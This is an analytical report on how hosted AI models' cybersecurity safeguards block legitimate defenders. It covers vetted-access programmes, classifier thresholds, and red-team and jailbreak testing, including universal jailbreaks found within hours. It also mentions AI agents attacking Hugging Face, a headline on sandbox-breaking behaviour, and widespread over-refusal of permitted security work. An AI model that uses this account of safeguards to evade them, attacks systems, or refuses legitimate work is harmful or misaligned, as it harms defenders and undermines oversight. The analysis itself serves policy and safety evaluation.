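Hugging Face also distributes models with fewer restrictions than GLM-5.2. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites research by the security company ThreatDown, which found more than 6,000 models on the platform that their makers described as "guardrail-free". These models had 22 million recorded downloads in 30 days. Download counts on the platform can be inflated, as the fake Privacy Filter showed, and most of the people who downloaded the models may have had harmless reasons. Hugging Face didn't need such a model for its investigation, because Z.ai's standard release of GLM-5.2 didn't refuse the work.

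### Would vetted access have been enough?

Hugging Face might have avoided many of the refusals if a provider had vetted it in advance and then blocked fewer of its requests. OpenAI already had a scheme for this. A month before the attack, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described that scheme and one that Anthropic was preparing, and pointed out that such schemes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

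OpenAI's rules would probably have allowed the investigation. *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even vetted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. Reading a log of somebody else's attack is none of these. But a model or classifier may still block a request that the rules permit. The most direct way to check would be to send the same log through a vetted account and count the refusals.

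Vetting by Anthropic would probably have helped less. Until August, its Cyber Verification Program reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Vetting might have let Hugging Face get more help from Opus, but Fable's safeguards would have stayed in place.

Either scheme would have had to be in place before the attack. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme, but announced this only on 21 July, eight days after the agents had stopped. By then the investigation with GLM-5.2 was well under way. Lee advises security chiefs that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This is a good argument against relying on special permission during an emergency, but a weaker one against using a hosted account that a team has arranged and tested beforehand with real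 malicious code.

Vetted access also would not have kept the evidence inside Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models for the investigation, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it, without either company knowing. Such a coincidence will be rare, but investigators often don't know at first who is responsible, and some will prefer not to share evidence with any outside company until they do.

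So vetting in advance could plausibly have prevented refusals, at least with OpenAI's models. Hugging Face would still have needed a local model to keep the log private, or to keep working if the provider's service failed.

### How others responded

Some people took the incident as a reason to remove safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote on X that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. This argument is strongest for tasks such as reading logs, which GLM-5.2 does well and which offer little to an attacker. It is weaker for tasks where hosted models are clearly ahead, because removing safeguards there would give attackers capabilities that they cannot yet get from a model they can download.

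Clement Delangue also went further than his company's disclosure, in which Hugging Face said explicitly that it was not arguing against safeguards. He wrote on X that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". He told Forlini that a team in the middle of an incident cannot risk having its account flagged, too. This risk is separate from a refusal, because a provider that suspects misuse could cut the team off from tasks the model would otherwise perform.

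Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, saw the refusals as an opportunity for Chinese competitors but didn't want American companies to drop their safeguards. Kothari told Reuters that the companies should replace uniform refusals with controlled access, so that different users get different capabilities.

Security professionals mostly drew practical lessons. Nearly 700 security chiefs joined a call about the incident on 23 July, and five days later the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, published their main conclusions. They recommended that organisations choose and test an open-weight model in advance and keep it ready, much as companies pay an incident-response firm to be on call. They also recommended that organisations check within a month that their models, including the open-weight fallback, would analyse malicious code during a live response,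 and rehearse within three months an investigation in which a model refuses to help.

Mari DeGrazia, who teaches a SANS course on local models for forensics, agrees that the incident shows the value of local models, but advises in *When Frontier Models Say No* against using only them. Commercial models are usually the best available, and many tasks can move between the two. For instance, an investigator could keep raw evidence on a local model and ask a hosted one to help write a program that sorts it.

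It is unclear how many organisations could do what Hugging Face did. Its business is hosting models, it had powerful processors to spare, and its staff could put a month-old model to work during an incident they had not prepared for. A commenter on its disclosure asked whether a company without such servers could get by with a model of 27 billion weights, which fits on a single good graphics processor. The incident is not evidence either way, because the team used a model more than 25 times as large. Four days after the disclosure, Hugging Face employees published a guide to self-hosting, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), to help others prepare. A small company might do better to ask its incident-response firm whether the firm keeps a suitable model ready.

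The providers responded mainly by widening access for vetted defenders. OpenAI encouraged other defenders to apply to its programme. Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the refusals, but on 21 August it announced that it would ease more of the blocks on Opus and Sonnet for vetted defenders and later give them access to Mythos-class models. It was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, including tools for incident response. Users of these products get a specific result, such as a list of patches, and cannot instruct the model themselves. This makes misuse harder, but it may not suit an investigator who needs to base each question on the previous answer.

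On 6 October Anthropic launched the expanded programme, which has three levels of access, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Each level includes Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block fewer requests. Anthropic's August announcement does not mention Hugging Face, so it is unclear how far the refusals influenced these decisions. Had the programme been in place in July, it would have removed one obstacle for Hugging Face if the company had already been vetted, but a team that applies only after an attack has begun may still have to wait for approval.

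## Why do safeguards block defenders, and does verified access solve it?

Hugging Face's experience was common. Many defenders were facing high refusal rates on all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Providers knowingly accept some of these refusals because their safeguards rely mostly on a request's text, and attackers and defenders often write the same text.

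Security work is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve attack or defence. Suppose an engineer at the bank hears of a flaw in its payment server's software. The engineer may want an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to find out whether the server is at risk. A thief would want the same program. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that defenders also use exploits as evidence that a bug matters and needs fixing first.

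### How GPT-5.6 screens a request

If the engineer asks GPT-5.6 Sol for the exploit, the request and the answer go through several checks, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes:

1. The model itself may refuse. OpenAI trained it to help with debugging, security education and searches for flaws that a human directs, but to decline malicious requests, such as those for advanced malware.
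2. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation is about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. It looks only at the topic, so it will almost certainly flag the engineer's request.
3. A second model, the safety reasoner, examines the flagged material, compares it with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.
4. While the model is writing, activation classifiers monitor its internal computations for patterns that suggest a harmful answer is coming. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has cleared it.
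5. Other software looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations. OpenAI may then review the account, tighten its filters, suggest that the user apply for verified access (a scheme that gives vetted defenders a hosted model with fewer blocks), or ban the user.

OpenAI introduced the activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 and has to train them separately for each model. Building this kind of check requires white-box access, so an operator of an open-weight model could do it with the right specialists, but a customer of a hosted model could not.

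Safeguards block some of the work that defenders do. Without verified access, users cannot get help with large automated searches for vulnerabilities or with exploits that chain several flaws together. The engineer's request for one exploit is a borderline case and might be blocked or allowed.

In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult conversations, the topic classifier and safety reasoner together caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases they should have caught, compared with 94.8% in biology. The miss rate isn't an attack success rate, because many of the test cases were borderline and other checks might have stopped some of those that got through. A serious attack also takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker had to get five steps past a filter that catches 80.6%, and the results were independent, all five would get through about three times in 10,000. A universal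 jailbreak gets past the filter at every step, so the results are no longer independent, which is why OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about single misses.

OpenAI also says Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" in cybersecurity than those of earlier models. Some of that activity must be legitimate, since OpenAI concedes the safeguards can obstruct harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Its test results include the share of dangerous cases caught but no false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the extra blocking affected defenders.

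Account monitoring can also affect an operator whose customers misbehave. If the bank's assistant sends every customer's messages through one API account, a few customers' attempts at misuse could make the whole account look suspicious. OpenAI lets operators attach an identifier to each end user's requests so that it can act against that user without disrupting the rest of the service.

### Anthropic's safety margin

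Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 also check both requests and answers, but Anthropic has explained more openly why they block harmless requests. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities in a program, which attackers or defenders might send. They also block requests in what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", which are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

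The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. A classifier might score each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger. Most harmful requests would score above 60, but a few innocently worded ones would score 45. A provider that blocks everything above 60 would miss those few. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch them, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60.

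The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who gets a request slightly past the classifier may obtain only material within the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. At the end of June, Anthropic thought every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was of this minor kind.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. For defenders who object to the margin, the relevant comparison is a later public release, which Anthropic might have chosen instead. A smaller margin would have been better for them only if the other safeguards were good enough without the extra margin.

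### Too strict for defenders, too loose for attackers

Even a very accurate filter will block far more defenders than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests a provider receives are malicious. The table compares two filters, using invented figures. The strict one catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones. The looser one catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.5%.

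| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 990 | 900 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 49,950 | 4,995 |
| Malicious share of all blocked requests | 1.9% | 15.3% |

With the strict filter, about 98% of the people who see a refusal have done nothing wrong, and ten malicious requests still get through. Critics can fairly complain about both, but neither complaint shows that the provider chose the wrong filter. Compared with the looser filter, the strict one stops 90 more malicious requests and blocks 44,955 more legitimate ones, or about 500 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one. The strict filter is worth using if answering a malicious request does more than 500 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. That seems likely for help with an attack on a power grid, but not for help with a simple password-guessing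 script.

False positives also add up over a long task. An investigator who sends 20 requests, each with a 5% chance of being mistakenly blocked, will finish without a block only 36% of the time. If the chance is 0.5%, that rises to 90%. Agents often send hundreds of requests, so even a low false-positive rate can repeatedly interrupt an automated investigation.

Defenders can also be blocked much more often than these averages indicate. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests come from defenders, and they suffer 16,000 of the strict filter's 49,950 false positives. The filter then blocks 80% of defenders' requests but only about 3.5% of everyone else's legitimate ones. A provider can therefore report few blocks overall while a team like Hugging Face's can hardly work. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5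 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure covers sessions on every subject and includes correct blocks, so it is not the false-positive rate for security work.

Moving a filter's threshold can only trade false positives for false negatives, or the reverse, but a better classifier can reduce both. This may have happened with Fable 5.2 in November. Blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests, and Anthropic considers the new model at least as well protected as its predecessor, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If Anthropic is right, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. But no classifier can separate two requests with identical text and context, so some false positives will remain unless the provider learns more about the user.

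### Identity as evidence

Verified access supplies that extra information. The rule that Hermon and colleagues proposed for hostile text in documents also applies to requests. The provider should block a request if the probability that it is malicious exceeds F/(F + H), where F is now the loss from blocking a legitimate request and H is the loss from answering a malicious one.

Suppose F is $10 and H is $10,000, so the threshold is about 0.1%. Among members of the public who ask for a particular exploit, perhaps 2% intend harm, so the provider should refuse. Among vetted security teams who ask for the same exploit, perhaps 0.02% do, so the provider should answer. The provider applies the same threshold to both groups but has different evidence about their intent.

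Under the same rule, vetting should not unlock everything. If a more powerful exploit could do $1 million of damage, the threshold falls to about 0.001%, and the provider should refuse even the vetted teams unless it can check them more thoroughly. The rule therefore leads to a scheme with several access levels, each with tighter checks and fewer blocks than the one below.

Identity checks show who applied for an account, but that person may not be the one using it a month later. A thief who takes over a vetted account gets the same access to the tools as its owner. To prevent this, OpenAI requires individual members to use physical security keys, small devices that a remote intruder cannot copy. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, according to OpenAI.

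Vetting the user also doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working for OpenAI, whose identity was not in doubt. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment (when a model pursues something its users did not want) as well as from misuse. It advises members to keep such models isolated from production systems and the open internet, specify which systems they may access, and monitor what they do. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* advertises that the company's next cyber model is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

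### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is part of a wider security programme, Daybreak, and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives members general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders, for jobs such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security research, including developing exploits and testing whether they work.

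Individuals, companies and governments can apply to OpenAI for verified access. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's identity, security experience and planned work. Individuals must be at least 18, and an administrator must apply on a company's behalf. Members must confirm in a legal statement that they will follow the rules, and OpenAI continues to monitor what they do. They may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into a product for others. A small firm therefore cannot use its supplier's access, though the supplier can presumably use the models to investigate the firm's systems if the firm gives permission.

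OpenAI measured the effect of each tier with an internal test of how often a model responds to advanced requests instead of refusing them. Examples include requests for chains of exploits or ways around a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

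Removing the filters around Sol raised its completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all of the refusals on this test came from the model's own training. A provider cannot switch that training off for one customer, and OpenAI had to train another model to reduce the refusals. Even its previous cyber model, built for vetted researchers, refused or failed to complete more than 40% of requests, and researchers complained about it.

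The test is weak evidence about an investigation like Hugging Face's, because it contains requests that would help someone break into a system. Blue may make a much larger difference to reading logs or analysing malware. OpenAI published no comparable completion rate for those tasks, although most members of Blue will want to do them.

A model that answers more often is not necessarily more capable. In another of OpenAI's tests, models had to find vulnerabilities in a program and write reports on them. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol, and OpenAI attributes this to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also did best, under the standard limit of 300 turns, on a difficult test of developing exploits for V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on a different exploit test and at judging how serious new flaws were. A team should compare both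 on its own work before seeking the more restricted one.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. These figures measure the model's ability and do not update the 95.0% completion rate.

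Access to the new model, GPT-6 Cyber, is narrower. OpenAI first gave it to selected members of Red and planned to include the others over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says every organisation in Red is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber has further requirements. OpenAI is also letting more organisations and individual researchers in Blue test GPT-6 Astra, its general model, for defensive work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says Astra is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that Astra, with suitable tools, can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

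### Mythos and Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. From April 2026 it gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In June, working with the US government, it offered Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and companies that run important infrastructure.

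Mythos is the same model as Fable, with safeguards lifted only in certain areas. Anthropic can therefore unlock a great deal by changing the checks around the model, but members of the scheme don't get a model that will do whatever they ask. OpenAI, by contrast, trained separate models for Red.

By November, any organisation with a beneficial use in cybersecurity could apply for Mythos through the expanded Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Shao reports that Google's Fairwind Program lets vetted defenders use Gemini 4 Argon without safeguards against cyber misuse. A defender turned down by one company can now try two others, but must apply to each separately.

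### The case for differential access

These schemes follow a strategy called differential access, which gives defenders better or earlier access to powerful tools than attackers get. How restrictive access should be depends on how risky the tool is. A developer can publish a low-risk model openly and encourage defenders to use it, limit a riskier model to vetted users and monitor them, and restrict the most dangerous models to a few trusted organisations.

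The main argument for verified access is that it gives defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, describes a "defender's window" before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. If defenders can use a strong model first, they can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Publishing the weights would give attackers the model at the same time, and strict filters for everyone would keep defenders from making full use of it during the window.

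Giving access to the right defenders can also protect people who would never qualify for it. If the maintainer of a widely used program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is a good reason to begin with software makers and security suppliers. But those granting access should also consider whether recipients can keep the tool secure, since a careless member might leak it or let an agent run uncontrolled on somebody else's system.

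A head start is useful only if defenders can repair what they find. Suppose a vetted team finds 500 flaws in a program whose maintainers can fix 20 a week. If attackers get a comparable model after 17 weeks, the maintainers will have fixed 340, and 160 will remain for attackers to find. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI is shifting the difficulty from finding bugs to checking them, repairing them and releasing the fixes.

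They calculate the cost of each confirmed flaw as (G + V)/(N × s), where G is the cost of generating reports, V the cost of checking them, N the number of reports and s the share that are genuine. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $2,000, and an expert needs an hour at $100 to check each one. If 10% are genuine, each confirmed flaw costs $1,020, of which $1,000 pays for the expert's time. Even free access to the model would save only $20 per flaw, whereas a more accurate model, with half its reports genuine, would reduce the cost to $204. The formula leaves out the maintainers' work of writing and releasing patches.

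### Who gets left out

Critics say that verified access favours large companies. The Hacker News (2026) names Accenture, Cisco, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and PwC among the first partners to use GPT-5.6-Cyber. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) welcomes the head start but points out that these companies depend on open-source projects that have no corporate security budget. The independent maintainers of those projects may receive a flood of reports from AI tools they cannot use themselves.

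OpenAI has responded to part of this objection. Individuals can apply to both tiers, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in credits for defenders. Open-source maintainers, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure can request subsidised access. But OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying does not guarantee access, funding or a particular timeline. Free access also doesn't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking the model's reports.

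Foreign defenders can be refused access or made to wait for it even if they can pay. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after the US export-control order in June, a set of American organisations got it back first, while international partners in Glasswing and other American ones had to wait. OpenAI is separately restricting access in countries it considers high-risk. This is sensible if a hostile government could pose as a security company or force one to share its account. But hospitals in those countries also need protection from ransomware, and their staff may be honest but unable to prove their identity to a provider. Defenders there have a stronger reason than most to prepare an open-weight model.

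### Delay and private control

The Hugging Face incident suggested that verified access works badly in an emergency, because OpenAI reviews every request before enabling access and may refuse. Large companies can apply in advance and test the account, but many small ones have no security staff who would think to do this.

Some of the delay is unavoidable, because an attacker would also claim to be facing an emergency. Providers could approve incident-response firms in advance, so that a victim could hire one instead of having to pass a check itself. This would make the providers' choice of firms even more important.

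OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these choices while competing to sell security products. Shao writes that OpenAI sees the security market as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, and that Gartner, a research firm, expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026. A provider might therefore favour its best customers, or turn down a rival that would use the model well for defence. These incentives are not evidence that any provider has done so, but they are a reason for providers to publish their criteria, report how many applicants they reject and let those applicants appeal. Governments could set the criteria, but companies and foreign defenders would then depend on the government as well as the provider.

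### Results that outsiders cannot check

Restricted access also makes research harder to verify, although outsiders can confirm some results. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in V8 that together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protections. OpenAI reported them to Google, which fixed the problem and gave it a public identification number. Google did not need access to the model, because a flaw can be demonstrated on the software.

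The claims about the models and their safeguards are harder to test. To reproduce the 95.0% completion rate, a researcher would need Red access, OpenAI's internal set of prompts and the same model version. OpenAI could let independent evaluators run the test and publish the results without releasing prompts that might help attackers. It could also have them measure completion rates for incident response in Blue, since those results would matter to more defenders.

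Pesoli and colleagues think defenders cannot safely depend on a few providers, because of cost, access, the difficulty of auditing the models and the loss of independence. They would still use the strongest hosted models, but combine them with open-weight models and conventional tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The bank could use a vetted account to search for flaws in its payment software, confirm each one with a conventional test its engineers can repeat, and keep an open-weight model for when the account doesn't work.

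## How well do hosted models' safeguards hold up when experts test them?

Verified access changes what vetted defenders can do, but everyone else, including attackers, still faces the ordinary safeguards. These safeguards justify blocking some legitimate work only if they also stop people who try to get past them. Providers and governments test this by red-teaming, in which skilled people attack a system with permission and report what they find. Red teams have jailbroken many leading hosted models, sometimes within hours. Some later models have been much harder to jailbreak, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that four outside teams had found no serious jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra.

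### What a jailbreak test measures

Both OpenAI and Anthropic expect some jailbreaks to exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that any model built with deep learning probably has universal jailbreaks. Anthropic suspects that no provider can yet achieve perfect resistance, according to a statement quoted in Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026). A customer therefore learns little from the discovery of another jailbreak without knowing how long an expert took to find it, how much it unlocks and how long it keeps working.

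The time it takes to find a jailbreak is a rough measure of what it costs an attacker. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes six hours costs $1,200, and one that takes 240 hours costs $48,000.

Breadth matters because only a universal jailbreak is likely to keep working through all the steps of a serious attack.

A jailbroken model may also do the work badly. Testers can check this by comparing its score on a set of tasks with the model's normal score. OpenAI uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, on which a model earns credit for each stage it completes towards a working exploit. GPT-6 Astra scores 100%. If a jailbroken Astra scored 30%, the attacker would have got past the safeguards but lost most of the model's ability. Because the V8 flaws are public, Astra's score may partly reflect memorization. In one task, it failed to exploit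 the flaw it was given but succeeded with another that it recalled.

Testers also need to repeat the attack after the provider fixes its safeguards. They should try variations too, since a filter that blocks only the original attack gives little protection.

All of this requires agreement on what the safeguards are meant to stop. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. They are meant to block help with ransomware, for example, but not with debugging or log analysis. Someone who gets Fable 5 to analyse a log after several refusals has got round a false positive and hasn't gained anything Anthropic meant to withhold.

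Safeguards greatly reduce how often a model complies when users simply ask for an exploit. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Red teams test what happens when users try to get around a refusal.

### AISI's tests up to GPT-5.6

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but breaking the best-protected models took longer and more sophisticated attacks. The expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

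That ratio doesn't show that the better-protected model was hard to jailbreak. If the easier one took ten minutes, the harder one took less than seven hours, which a determined criminal could spend in a day. The improvement also applied only to certain kinds of malicious request, and safeguard quality varied between models.

AISI later tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. Because OpenAI had chosen the requests, the model's answers to them were clearly safeguard failures.

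OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The updates may have been effective, but customers had to rely on OpenAI's assurance, even though the earlier version had failed on every request in the set.

GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July 2026. Penligent, a security vendor, summarises the OpenAI system card's account of AISI's work on the model. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

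AISI had therefore found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The results also give no evidence that jailbreaking had become harder since GPT-5.5, because "within hours" is about as long as the six hours AISI had needed before. They are the strongest evidence in this series against relying on a provider's safeguards to keep capable attackers away from a model.

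OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used computing equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 processor for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. In such a search, one model repeatedly attacks another, using its responses to guide the next attempt, and makes far more attempts than a human team could. OpenAI has also trained a specialised attacker, GPT-Red, which improves by competing against other models. These searches can find many weaknesses cheaply, but AISI's human experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

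### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic reported a much better result when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. Participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

By the rule of three, Anthropic could be 95% confident that testers like these would need more than about 330 hours on average to find each universal jailbreak. A large community of attackers could still put in 330 combined hours within a few days.

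The calculation also assumes that each hour is an independent attempt. If 100 people spend ten hours each trying the same familiar ideas, they may learn little more than one person would. Even so, AISI's experts needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, so if the bounty hunters had been as skilled and Fable 5 no harder to jailbreak, they would have been extremely unlikely to find nothing. Either Fable 5 was considerably harder or the bounty hunters were less effective, perhaps because they had less access. The two results alone can't show which.

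Hall writes for 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI that tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. Hall's article also reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, a drop of 30% and then 88%.

0DIN counted any jailbreak in its catalogue that still worked, while the bounty hunters were looking for universal ones, so its count of 11 does not contradict Anthropic's result. Hall calls 11 a minimum. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after releasing it and before 0DIN's community of researchers could try new ideas on it.

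Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the counts don't show what share of the jailbreaks failed, and the article doesn't grade the 11 by the harm they could do. A catalogue of old jailbreaks favours a provider that has trained against the same ones. The counts show that attackers can reuse less of their old work, but not how long they would take to find something new. 0DIN sells a tool for this kind of scanning, which gives it a reason to argue that routine scanning is important, though less obviously a reason to report such a low number.

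Some of the fall may have come from Fable 5's unusually large safety margin, since stricter blocking stops more jailbreaks but also more legitimate work. A count of working jailbreaks is therefore more informative when reported with the share of legitimate requests the same safeguards block.

### Was the famous Fable 5 jailbreak real?

A few days before Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in response to a US government order, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published a jailbreak of the model that spread widely online. Hall treats the jailbreak as genuine and blames it for the order, although other accounts trace the order to a report from Amazon. Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported by the end of June to be minor.

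Both sides could be describing the same outputs, because people use the word "jailbreak" for very different things. Some published jailbreaks only make a model reveal its hidden instructions, which Anthropic doesn't try to prevent. Others may only get a model to answer requests in the safety margin, such as a request to find a flaw that other tools can already find.

Even when the Fable 5 app gives real help with an attack, that help might not come from Fable 5. Anthropic says its classifiers divert cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as that model on cyber tasks. Someone who gets an exploit from the app may have jailbroken Opus 4.8, which seems easier, judging by 0DIN's counts. The same doubt applies to 0DIN's own 11, because Hall doesn't say which model produced the answers.

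An independent tester could settle the dispute by running the published jailbreak on clearly forbidden tasks, recording which model answered each one and checking whether the answers worked. AISI's test of GPT-5.5 took the first of these steps, using requests that OpenAI had classed as malicious. Hall reports no such test of the viral jailbreak. Its popularity shows that it was easy to obtain, but doesn't show that it was serious, though easy access does make a serious jailbreak worse.

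### GPT-6 Astra and the later Fable models

The most detailed recent results come from OpenAI's GPT-6 series. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. For Astra, it also trained the model itself to resist jailbreaks, whereas its work on GPT-5.6 had focused mainly on the systems around the model.

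OpenAI tested this training with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, without the classifiers and monitors that protect the public service. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Cybersecurity | High-risk biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 97.3% |

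The figures exaggerate the improvement because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise its training examples. Astra's high scores are therefore some evidence that it resists unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor guide to how often an ordinary jailbreak would have worked on it.

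Astra's 91.5% would also be a poor score if nothing else protected the model. If an attacker tried ten of the cybersecurity prompts at random, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get past the model about 59% of the time. OpenAI runs a stricter test in which attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

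In the public service, an attacker also has to get past the classifiers. If the classifiers caught 80% of the prompts that beat the model, only 1.7% of all attack prompts would succeed. But a single attack may beat both layers, since attackers can look for one that does. OpenAI tries to make this harder in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses.

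OpenAI then tested Astra with all its safeguards in place. Neither the cyber jailbreaks reported in earlier tests nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's repairs last, because they held on a new model and against attacks that differed from the originals. However, it comes from OpenAI staff checking their own repairs.

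The safeguards did less well against searches for new kinds of attack, which found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI introduced mitigations and is still testing them. It estimates that one part of its automated testing used 200,000 processor-hours, counting only the computing for Astra, not the attacking models.

OpenAI also had four private red-teaming organisations attack Astra's safeguards. They looked for jailbreaks that got the model to do prohibited tasks and left it capable enough to complete them. They first tried promising jailbreaks on a small part of ExploitBench and were to use the full benchmark to measure how much skill the model kept. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

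This is a much better result than GPT-5.6's eight weeks earlier, but the conditions differed. A government institute tested GPT-5.6, while private companies working with OpenAI tested Astra, and OpenAI decided which jailbreaks qualified. OpenAI also doesn't say how many hours the four teams spent, so nobody can calculate a limit like the one for Fable 5. Most importantly, OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, so the four teams' failure to find a qualifying one doesn't prove that Astra was free of weaknesses.

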